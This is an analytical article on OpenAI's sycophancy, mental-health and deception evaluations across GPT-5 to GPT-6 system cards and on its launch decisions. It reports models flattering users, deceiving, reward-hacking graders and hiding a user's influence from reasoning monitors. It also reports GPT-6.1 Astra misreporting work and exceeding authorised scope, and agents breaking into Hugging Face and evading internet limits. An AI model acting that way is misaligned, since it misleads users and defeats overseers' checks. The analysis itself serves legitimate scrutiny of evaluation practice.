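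The public Model Spec covers sycophancy, but OpenAI describes it as partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go", not as a claim that its models already behave that way. A model can therefore fall short of the Spec without OpenAI having to withhold it from release.

### Can a vague promise be a good one?

The vague wording can reasonably be defended. OpenAI admitted that behaviour issues "aren't perfectly quantifiable today", and researchers still disagree about what counts as sycophancy. A numerical limit might have covered the wrong form of the problem. It would also have given engineers a score to train towards, creating the same risk of reward hacking that Meta faced with its heart reactions. Most importantly, a promise to act only when a score passed a threshold would have repeated OpenAI's April mistake of trusting numbers over judgement.

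Almost any launch is compatible with a promise this loose. If OpenAI releases another model that flatters people, it can say that the testers' doubts were too weak to justify a delay. Nobody outside the company could show otherwise, and employees might find it hard to dispute internally.

I̶t is also possible to make a promise checkable without a numerical limit.

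## Did OpenAI build sycophancy evaluations, and what do they measure?

OpenAI built a sycophancy evaluation and published the first results in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. The results were good, but OpenAI left out much of the information needed to interpret them. Its system cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant reported how well the models followed OpenAI's policies in difficult conversations, including ones about mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT), but gave no sycophancy score. Those tests cover some sycophantic behavior but leave out most ordinary flattery.

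### The GPT-5 score

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has a short section on sycophancy. It says that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than post-training does, so OpenAI changed the training for GPT-5. OpenAI scored how sycophantic the model's responses were in conversations representative of real use, then used the score as a reward signal.

OpenAI measured the result in two ways. The offline evaluation used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad answer. For the online measurement, OpenAI estimated how common sycophancy was in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests.

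| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Online prevalence compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | Baseline |
| gpt-5-main, the fast model | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model | 0.040 | Not reported |

OpenAI wrote in the card that gpt-5-main did nearly three times better than GPT-4o, "scoring 0.145 and 0.052, respectively". Lower scores are better, so this wording seems to give the new model the worse score. The card's table lists the scores correctly, with 0.052 for gpt-5-main and 0.145 for GPT-4o.

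The offline score fell by 64% for gpt-5-main and by 72% for gpt-5-thinking. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI later claimed a reduction of more than two-thirds. That slightly overstates the offline result for gpt-5-main and fits the online figures better.

The 0.145 score could be the share of answers that a grader marked as sycophantic, or an average on some scale. OpenAI did not give a margin of error or the number of test messages. It also did not say whether it was scoring flattery, agreement with false claims, validation, or a mixture. This matters because a model can do well on one form of sycophancy and badly on another.

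For its test of factual errors, OpenAI had people independently assess claims that its grading model had checked, and reported that they agreed with the model 75% of the time. It reported no such check for sycophancy, where one would have been at least as useful, given how much experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy.

The online figures have the advantage of coming from ordinary conversations, not ones selected for difficulty. But OpenAI called them preliminary and gave only relative changes, so a 69% fall could mean that sycophantic answers went from 10% of the total to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

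OpenAI compared GPT-5 with "the most recent GPT-4o model", not with the build it had withdrawn in April. The results are evidence that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than the model it was replacing, but they don't show that the new evaluation would have caught the April update. OpenAI could have tested this by checking whether the withdrawn build scored far above 0.145. A score close to 0.145 would have suggested that the evaluation was measuring something other than the fault in that build.

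### Training on the score

Using the score as a reward probably made GPT-5 less sycophantic, but it also made the score less reliable as a test. Sycophantic answers that the grader fails to recognise still get good scores, so the model could learn to produce them, a form of reward hacking.

A hypothetical example shows how a sycophancy score can improve more than the model's behaviour. Suppose a model gives 100 sycophantic answers, of which 60 gush openly and 40 quietly endorse a bad plan. The grader detects 90% of the gushing answers but only 20% of the quiet ones, so it flags 62. Training then cuts the gushing answers to 10 and leaves the quiet ones unchanged, so the grader flags 17. The number of flagged answers has fallen by 73%, but the number of sycophantic answers has fallen by only half, and four in five of those that remain are the quiet kind that the grader usually misses. Steven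 Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, warned of roughly this outcome in the week of the rollback.

OpenAI did not say whether the offline evaluation used the same grader as the training, or whether any of its messages also appeared in the training conversations. The online measurement partly addresses the possible overlap in messages because it used live traffic. It does not address the possible reuse of the grader, because the same grader would have missed the same kinds of sycophancy in live answers.

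OpenAI could make the score more convincing by keeping the test messages out of training, using a different grader, and having people rate a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The strongest evidence would come from outside researchers using their own definitions and prompts, since OpenAI could not have trained on a test it had never seen.

For other tests, OpenAI has taken steps to separate the test material from training or acknowledged the need to do so. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, warns that OpenAI's tests for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) shared some data with training, so they could not show how the model would handle new attacks. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fixed tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Half the prompts in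 each test came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI also built several of Astra's alignment tests after it had finished training the model. The sycophancy section of the GPT-5 system card mentions no comparable safeguard.

### Tests for emotional reliance and mental health

OpenAI said in the GPT-5 card that it was also researching emotional dependency and mental distress, which were hard to measure partly because they seemed rare. It was asking clinicians and human-computer interaction researchers to comment on its definitions and methods. Less than twelve weeks later, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two tests.

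Both evaluations are part of the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's offline set of difficult conversations modelled on real use. One tests whether the model breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The other tests how it answers users who show signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. A grading model judges whether each answer violates OpenAI's policy, and the score, called not_unsafe, is the share of answers that do not.

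OpenAI used the tests to compare two versions of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. The later version, from 3 October, came after OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts.

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 49.3% to 2.4% |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | 72.7% to 7.4% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, and it warned that the error rates did not represent average use. A score of 0.273 therefore does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled nearly three-quarters of its conversations with people in a mental health crisis. The August version launched before the tests existed, so OpenAI scored it afterwards.

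Choosing test cases this way can exaggerate an improvement. If two equally good models each fail 10% of prompts, independently of each other, and testers keep only the prompts that the first model failed, the first model scores 0 and the second scores 0.9. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, because the August model passed about half the emotional-reliance cases. OpenAI also designed the October update to improve this behaviour, so much of the gain is probably real.

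The size of the improvement is less certain. Failures fell by 95% on the emotional-reliance test and by 90% on the mental-health test, while OpenAI claimed more generally that the update had reduced undesired answers by 65% to 80%. The general claim is the better guide to the change users saw, though OpenAI does not explain in the addendum how it arrived at those figures.

The new tests are relevant to the most dangerous kind of sycophancy. A competent grader should fail an answer that validates a user's delusion, and would probably also fail ChatGPT's praise for the user who had stopped their medication. But ChatGPT's praise for the excrement-on-a-stick business plan would presumably pass both tests, because bad business advice isn't a sign of dependence or psychosis. A model could therefore improve a great deal on these tests and still flatter users.

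OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November, describes both tests as additions to the baseline evaluations the company runs in its safety review before deployment. This is close to what OpenAI had promised for sycophancy in May, but it covers a narrower set of problems.

### Why a small trial can miss rare failures

For GPT-5.1, OpenAI also published early online measurements covering mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It cautioned that the measurements had wide error bars because bad answers in these areas are extremely rare and its A/B tests are relatively small.

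The following calculation shows the problem, starting from a real estimate. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI forecast that about 0.02% of answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, would break the policy on mental health. The trial sizes are invented, and so is the assumption that a new model is 50% worse than the old one.

| Answers in each group | Expected failures, old model | Chance variation | Expected failures, new model | Gap divided by its chance variation |
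|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10 | about 3 | 15 | 1.0 |
| 500,000 | 100 | 10 | 150 | 3.2 |
| 5,000,000 | 1,000 | about 32 | 1,500 | 10 |

When failures are rare and independent, their number typically varies by about the square root of the expected number. A group in which OpenAI expects 10 failures could easily have 7 or 13, since the square root of 10 is about 3. The new model's count varies too, so with 50,000 answers in each group, the expected gap of 5 failures is no larger than the variation from chance alone, and OpenAI could not tell a model that is 50% worse from bad luck. It would need about ten times as many answers to detect the difference with some confidence, and in practice it might need more, because failures often come in clusters from the same user or long conversation.

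If 5% of answers contained everyday flattery, a sample of 50,000 answers would include about 2,500 flattering ones, give or take about 50 by chance. Even a small trial could therefore measure this kind of sycophancy well if someone counted those answers. This is one reason to trust the early online figures for GPT-5's sycophancy more than the early online figures for mental health. The April 2025 trial may also have been large enough to reveal the problem.

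GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the offline test of emotional reliance but better in the online measurement, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the online result. The results can both be right because the offline test measures how a model behaves once a conversation has already gone wrong, while the online measurement tracks how often things go wrong in ordinary use. The offline conversations are typically very long, and OpenAI puts bad answers from past models in their earlier turns.

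By July 2026 OpenAI had a method it calls deployment simulation, which avoids the size limit of the small trials. It takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, has the new model replace the final answer with its own, and labels the new answers automatically. No user sees the new answers, so the size of the test doesn't depend on how many people OpenAI is willing to expose to an untested model. OpenAI had already published experimental estimates of this kind in the system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5.

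OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with the model's actual behaviour. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for policy violations and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. That is accurate enough to reveal a large change, but OpenAI says its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It also did not correct for testing many categories at once, so a few false alarms are likely.

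Simulated deployment would work well for detecting flattery, since a single answer is often enough to show it. But when OpenAI discussed the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrote about concealed uncertainty, misreported work and fabricated facts, and did not mention sycophancy. The method is less suited to testing how a model responds to a user who slips into delusion over several hours, because it replaces only the last answer and an older model wrote all the earlier ones.

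### Simulated conversations

OpenAI addressed that weakness with another kind of test, introduced in its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026). A simulated user has a long conversation with the model, and each of the user's messages depends on the model's earlier answers. OpenAI describes these users as realistic but adversarial. The tests cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

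OpenAI also changed how it grades the tests. In the older ones, it grades only the final answer in a conversation that the model being tested mostly did not write. In the new ones, it grades every answer the model gives and reports the share that complies with its policies. OpenAI said it made the change partly because some of the older tests were saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the results to distinguish between them.

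A conversation that changes with the model's replies tests gradual validation better than a fixed transcript does. A model may reject a delusion at first but accept it in small steps, agreeing first that the user has noticed something odd, then that it may be significant, then that other people are hiding it. A fixed transcript cannot show whether the model would have taken the first step.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for its August updates to ChatGPT, gives scores for six models and versions that ChatGPT users have had.

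| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.911 |

The mental-health and emotional-reliance scores were already close to the maximum in March and have shown no steady trend since. The simulated tests in these two areas may be nearing saturation, as the fixed tests did. Self-harm scores vary much more, and their fall from the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol was statistically significant.

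OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most ChatGPT use happens at that setting. It also warned readers not to compare results across system cards, since it keeps changing its policies, graders and test data. The mental health scores of 0.926 in October 2025 and 0.981 in August 2026 come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

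The August card also has a separate set of tests for users under 18, to whom OpenAI applies stricter rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance in these tests, compared with 0.937 for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI found no statistically significant differences between the generations on the teen tests as a whole. For adults, the August card's table of fixed tests no longer has rows for emotional reliance or mental health, because OpenAI had moved both to the simulated conversations.

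### The clinicians' benchmark

In October 2026, Digital Trends reported that OpenAI had developed another mental-health benchmark with help from more than 80 licensed experts. It assesses whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgent situations, and encourages the user to seek human help when necessary. It covers crises as well as everyday conversations about relationships, stress and difficult personal situations.

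This brings the benchmark closer to testing for ordinary sycophancy than the earlier tests. Someone who describes a quarrel with a partner may want to hear that they were right. A model that simply agrees breaks no rule about psychosis or dependence, but a benchmark that rewards good questions could still score that answer low. It would measure flattery only indirectly, as one of several ways to give poor support.

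OpenAI also claimed, according to the same article, that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of answers during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The article did not name the models. The 99% figure probably comes from a later model or a revised test, because the best self-harm score in the August card was 96.7%. The later model could be GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI reported in September that Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulated conversation.

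If the 99% is a share of answers, as in the system cards, the share of conversations without a failure could be much lower. Suppose each conversation has 20 answers and failures occur independently. At 99% compliance, about 18% of conversations would include at least one bad answer, and at 86%, about 95% would. If the failures were instead concentrated in conversations where every answer was bad, the figures would be 1% and 14%. Under either assumption, the newer models are far safer than the older one in these simulations. But the simulated users are adversarial, so these figures don't estimate how often real users get a bad answer.

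### Did the sycophancy score survive?

The table shows what OpenAI measured in successive cards. Its middle column covers each card's safety, health and alignment sections, where a sycophancy score would belong.

| Card | Sycophancy score | Related tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Yes, offline and online | Factual errors, deception |
| GPT-5 addendum, October 2025 | None | Emotional reliance and mental health, in fixed conversations |
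| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | None | The same fixed tests, with early online measurements |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | None | The same fixed tests; deception in A/B traffic |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | None | Simulated conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | None | Simulated conversations; forecasts of rare failures |
| GPT-5.6 updates, August 2026 | None | Simulated conversations; emotional reliance among teenagers |
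| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None | Simulated conversations; emotional reliance among teenagers; deception about coding work |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna appendix, September 2026 | None | The same kinds of test as for Astra |

Sol and Luna are the cheaper models in the GPT-6 family. When OpenAI added them to the Astra card, they were available in its work and coding products but not yet in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, as Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) noted. OpenAI put Luna into ordinary conversations for free users in early October. OpenAI's index of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, lists a separate update for the October versions of both models.

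OpenAI's deception tests are not a substitute for sycophancy evaluations. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, under a definition that included fabricated citations, false claims about using tools, and answers that sounded more confident than the model's internal reasoning. A flattering answer can count as deceptive if it describes a plan as excellent when the reasoning describes it as weak, but there is no mismatch to detect if the reasoning is flattering too.

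Two tests in the July 2026 card come close to measuring sycophantic agreement. In one, a patient suggests a diagnosis, and in the other, a user suggests the answer to a moral question. Both examine whether the suggestion affected the model's conclusion, but OpenAI scores how well a monitor can detect that influence by reading the model's written reasoning. On the moral questions, the user's suggestion appeared less often in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning than in GPT-5.5's, which made the influence harder to detect. OpenAI did not report how often either model changed its answer to match the user's suggestion.

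The clearest sign that OpenAI had stopped publishing a sycophancy score was its 29 October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna for free users, subscribers to the cheaper Go plan and logged-out users. In release notes quoted in Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, OpenAI said it wanted more concise answers and less "excessively flattering language" (in translation). But the AI news site Mixed pointed out that the announcement included no sample conversations and no comparison of how flattering the old and new versions were, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

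OpenAI published other results for the update, which were mostly worse than the previous version's, but they don't show how much flattery the update removed. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna had made in August. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, average answers became 12% shorter, and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 even after an adjustment for length. On MentalHealthBench, which may be the benchmark that the 80 experts helped to shape, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68. Infobae gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the old version's was similar, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real.

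The lack of a published score doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped testing for sycophancy. OpenAI did not promise in May 2025 to publish the results, and a system card leaves out much of the review. It may still score every candidate model for sycophancy, or use the score as a training reward. OpenAI presumably had some reason to think the October update was less flattering, but that could have been a test result or just the impression of staff in a vibe check.

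Tom's Guide reports that when OpenAI revised the Model Spec in mid-October 2026, it removed most of its detailed style instructions and said that the model's tone should adapt to each person's preferences. Under that rule, a grader has to decide whether warm praise is sycophantic when the user has asked for warmth. A single sycophancy score for all users would therefore be harder to define than it was in August 2025, but OpenAI could still publish separate scores for false agreement and unearned praise.

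## Has a behaviour problem ever stopped or delayed a launch?

OpenAI has publicly cancelled one model because of how it behaved. In September 2026 it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long and complex tasks, because it had misreported its work and gone beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI has not reported stopping a launch because of sycophancy or a tester's unease. Before cancelling Astra, it had released several ChatGPT models that did worse than their predecessors on its own tests of mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm.

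### GPT-5.1 did worse than the model it replaced

The first clear test of the May 2025 promise came that November, with GPT-5.1. OpenAI had just retrained GPT-5 Instant, in October, to respond better to users in distress or at risk of becoming dependent on ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational, lost part of that gain. The scores are the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policy:

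| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.785 |

OpenAI called both of Instant's falls slight, but the new model failed about twice as often as the old one on the mental health test (11.7% of answers, up from 5.6%) and about four times as often on the emotional reliance test (5.5%, up from 1.4%). These are not failure rates for ordinary use.

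OpenAI didn't say outright why it went ahead. Alongside the scores, it noted that the drops were small and that GPT-5.1 Instant still beat the August model. It also reported early A/B test results, all with low statistical confidence, in which GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly better than the October model on mental health, about the same on self-harm, and worse on emotional reliance. OpenAI said it would keep investigating after launch.

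The comparison with August is the weakest of these points, because OpenAI had already replaced the August model, partly for handling these conversations badly, and the launch would move users off the October model. The uncertainty is a better reason, but in May OpenAI had promised to act on imperfect evidence even when live results looked good. Instant appeared worse on emotional reliance in both offline and live results. Under a strict reading of the promise, OpenAI would have held back GPT-5.1 Instant until it knew more.

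In OpenAI's defence, the test was only weeks old and still changing. OpenAI gave the August model 0.507 for emotional reliance in October and 0.688 in November. A fall of 4 points is a weak reason to block a launch when an unchanged model's score can move by 18, although OpenAI did report the October model and GPT-5.1 side by side in November.

### GPT-5.2 recovered, but some deception scores got worse

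About a month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The mental-health score rose from 0.883 to 0.995 for Instant and from 0.684 to 0.915 for Thinking. Thinking's score for emotional reliance also recovered, from 0.785 to 0.955. OpenAI wrote that both models had especially improved in these areas, but Instant's score for emotional reliance fell again, from 0.945 to 0.938, though a change that small may be due to chance.

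The deception results are more relevant to the promise, because in May 2025 OpenAI had named deception as a possible reason to stop a launch. In one test, researchers ask the model about a chart but remove the image, to see whether it answers anyway.

| Deception rate | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts that had drawn deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
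| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, flexible format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

OpenAI attributed part of the missing-image result to prompts that demanded a strict format, such as only a whole number, which the model followed instead of admitting that it could not see the image. That does not explain why the rate also rose when the format was flexible. In some of the coding tasks, the model tried to write a whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI called this "arguably benign" because the model had not falsely claimed success.

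This launch is easier to defend than GPT-5.1's, because deception in live traffic had fallen by almost four-fifths and OpenAI had measured the behaviour directly rather than users' opinion of the model.

OpenAI also mentioned "safety launch requirements" in the GPT-5.2 card, which suggests that some tests have a minimum score. It used the phrase when discussing a test of self-harm prompts with images. Staff checked the failures by hand, found that the grader had wrongly marked some acceptable answers as unsafe, and concluded that the model met the requirements, which OpenAI did not specify.

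Checking only the failures can raise a model's score but can't lower it. If a grader wrongly fails 3 answers in 100 and wrongly passes another 3, reviewing the failures corrects only the first 3. OpenAI investigated another poor score for GPT-5.5, its main model in spring 2026. It traced the score, 0.868 on hate speech, to requests to translate offensive text, which its policy allows. That explanation may well be correct, but a fair check would also sample the answers that passed.

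### Later launches with worse scores

GPT-5.3 Instant followed in March 2026, and OpenAI relied more openly on live results to justify the launch. The self-harm score fell from 0.923 to 0.895 on the fixed test and from 0.920 to 0.911 in simulated conversations. The score for disallowed sexual content fell from 0.926 to 0.866. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable self-harm answers in live trials. For sexual content, it pointed to separate safeguards in ChatGPT meant to limit what reaches users.

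The model also did 10.1% worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on criteria for emergency triage, especially when to ask for more information before sending someone for care. But it was better at asking for missing information in general and at admitting uncertainty.

OpenAI gave similar reasons in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) in May, and again in August when it made GPT-5.6 Sol the model for paying ChatGPT users. The failure rates below are calculated from the published scores, and both rates in each pair come from the same card.

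| Launch | Test | Old model's failures | New model's failures | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Self-harm, fixed | 7.7% | 10.5% | No increase seen in live trials |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Sexual content | 7.4% | 13.4% | Separate safeguards in ChatGPT |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Emotional reliance | 0.5% | 3.7% | Not statistically significant; no increase seen live |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Sexual content | 14.3% | 19.4% | Significant; separate safeguards |
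| GPT-5.5 Instant | Gore | 13.3% | 29.7% | Significant; extra limits for under-18s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Self-harm, simulated | 3.3% | 9.9% | Significant; no increase seen live |

The tests on sexual content and gore have little to do with sycophancy, but they show how OpenAI responds when a model clearly gets worse. OpenAI runs them without ChatGPT's outer safeguards, to check that the model's "underlying behavior meets our safety bar". But when that behaviour got worse on sexual content, OpenAI cited the same safeguards it had excluded from the tests.

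Emotional reliance is the closest of these categories to sycophancy. GPT-5.5 Instant failed that test about seven times as often as its predecessor, but OpenAI said the difference was not statistically significant. That is possible if the test was small. With 200 answers from each model, the rates would mean about 1 failure for the predecessor and 7 for GPT-5.5 Instant, and chance would produce a gap at least that lopsided about 7% of the time. With 2,000 answers from each, the counts would be about 10 and 74, and chance would be very unlikely to produce that gap. OpenAI did not report how many answers it tested.

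OpenAI had promised to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", so it would be unreasonable to ignore a difference just because it may be noise. Such a difference doesn't prove that a model has become worse, but OpenAI's testers could not have proved that in April 2025 either. Most qualitative signals will never count if they must first reach statistical significance.

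OpenAI also compares each model mainly with the one just before it, so several tolerable declines can add up. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, the sexual content score fell from 0.940 for GPT-5.2 Instant to 0.857 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.806 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The failure rate therefore roughly tripled over two launches, from 6% to 19.4%.

OpenAI then fixed much of the problem through updates. In figures published in August, OpenAI scored the original GPT-5.5 Instant at 0.836 on sexual content and the May update at 0.989. The June update scored much better on self-harm in simulated conversations, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it about six weeks later, lost about half of that gain.

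Delaying GPT-5.6 Sol over self-harm would have left users with a model that made more false statements, and hallucination was on the same May 2025 list as deception. OpenAI reported that Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, and Sol did much better on questions from clinicians. During a delay, OpenAI could have used a later version of GPT-5.5 Instant for sensitive conversations, since it had mentioned routing users to safer models as an option when it launched GPT-5.1.

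A more recent launch, the 29 October update to GPT-6 Luna, went ahead even though hallucination itself had got worse.

None of the safety sections for these ChatGPT launches cites testers' impressions of a model's personality as a reason to launch or wait. The closest is OpenAI's statement that manual and automated testing supported the extra safeguards on sexual content in GPT-5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised OpenAI's handling of the April update, saw no improvement on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm in his review *GPT 5.5*, and noted that the measures tested only whether the model had violated a policy. A tester might notice an ingratiating manner that breaks no policy.

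### Did OpenAI repeat its April 2025 reasoning?

In both April 2025 and 2026, OpenAI gave encouraging results from live users more weight than an internal warning. In 2025, it looked at whether users liked the model and kept using it, but in 2026 it looked for harmful answers in sensitive conversations, a check that users' approval should not affect much. It also published the unfavourable scores in 2026, whereas it had told users nothing about its testers' doubts before the 2025 launch.

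OpenAI can also reasonably give live results more weight than offline ones, because few people may encounter a decline that appears only in unusually difficult or adversarial conversations.

The strength of the live evidence depends on how much worse a model has become, though. OpenAI published neither the failure rate for self-harm in its trials nor the number of answers it checked. In the smallest trial from the earlier example, each model gives 50,000 answers, and the old one is expected to fail about 10 times. On the fixed self-harm test, GPT-5.3 Instant failed about 1.4 times as often as its predecessor. At that ratio, it would fail about 14 times in the trial, and the difference of 4 is smaller than the chance variation of about 5. With a trial that size, OpenAI would probably have seen no clear increase even if there was one.

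GPT-5.6 Sol failed three times as often as its predecessor in simulated conversations. If the failure rate had also tripled in the trial, a trial with about 10 failures for the predecessor would show about 30 for Sol, a gap roughly three times the chance variation. If OpenAI's trial was at least that large, the lack of an increase is fairly good evidence that the problem was confined to adversarial conversations.

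In March, OpenAI said it would continue monitoring after launch and investigate why its offline and live results differed. It repeated this almost word for word in May and again in August, but did not say in either safety discussion what it had found. It also did not mention checking for flattery in these trials, so an update like the one in April 2025 could pass them all.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

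The strongest evidence that OpenAI can stop a launch over behaviour came on 28 September 2026. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October, but shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its task without checking with the user.

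Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorised scope and reporting back on its work. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, she told the Journal that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not identify.

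The model was better in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that it wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. The last improvement may be connected to the fault. Users get annoyed when a model gives up at the first obstacle, but a model trained to persist may find a way around a restriction it should have respected. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes the model reaching for outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Jain told the Journal that the right balance was still hard to find.

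This case fits the May 2025 promise better than any other. The promise listed deception and reliability, and reliability arguably covers a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI cancelled the release even though it had a more capable product, a planned date and a developer conference the next day. The new model had done worse than its predecessor, but so had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI released anyway.

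The cancellation shows that a measured behaviour problem can stop a launch, but not that OpenAI would now trust an expert who thinks a popular model feels slightly off. Jain cited evaluations, not testers' impressions, and the reported reasons did not include sycophancy. The reports also did not mention an A/B test with good results that OpenAI had to overrule.

OpenAI may also have applied a stricter standard than it did to earlier models. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, partly to strengthen its "alignment training and thresholds". By late September, a model that ignored the limits of its task looked much more dangerous than a chatbot that wrote an answer about a missing image. OpenAI said the cancellation was separate from the training pause it had announced the week before, after another agent got around its internet restrictions.

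### What became of the model

OpenAI said it would investigate the decline and hoped to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model in later versions of GPT-6.

The next Astra-related release, GPT-6.1 Terra, came out in October and was a different model from the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents it as a fast, cheap successor to GPT-5.6 Terra for tasks such as filling in forms and editing videos. OpenAI's index of safety documents lists Terra's safety results as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. According to the Russian-language summary in InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), Terra follows instructions more strictly than its predecessor and tells users openly about obstacles that keep it from finishing a task. GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short in two similar areas, but InfoCity reports no test comparing the two models.

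OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November in place of the cancelled model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. The cancelled model had been planned for October, so users waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new Astra model. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests because of the new models' abilities in areas such as hacking and AI research. Neither article reported how GPT-6.2 Astra did on the two evaluations where the cancelled model had done badly. Without those results, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed the behaviour, contained it with monitoring, or did some of both.

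Passing such tests would not settle the question either. Six days after releasing the original GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the card that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

### Other delays

OpenAI has delayed launches for reasons unrelated to personality. In August 2026 it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) later reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release above the "critical" threshold.

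In summer 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone could have downloaded. Sam Altman wanted more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI can withdraw a ChatGPT update in about a day, as it did with GPT-4o, so it has less reason to wait for certainty before releasing one.

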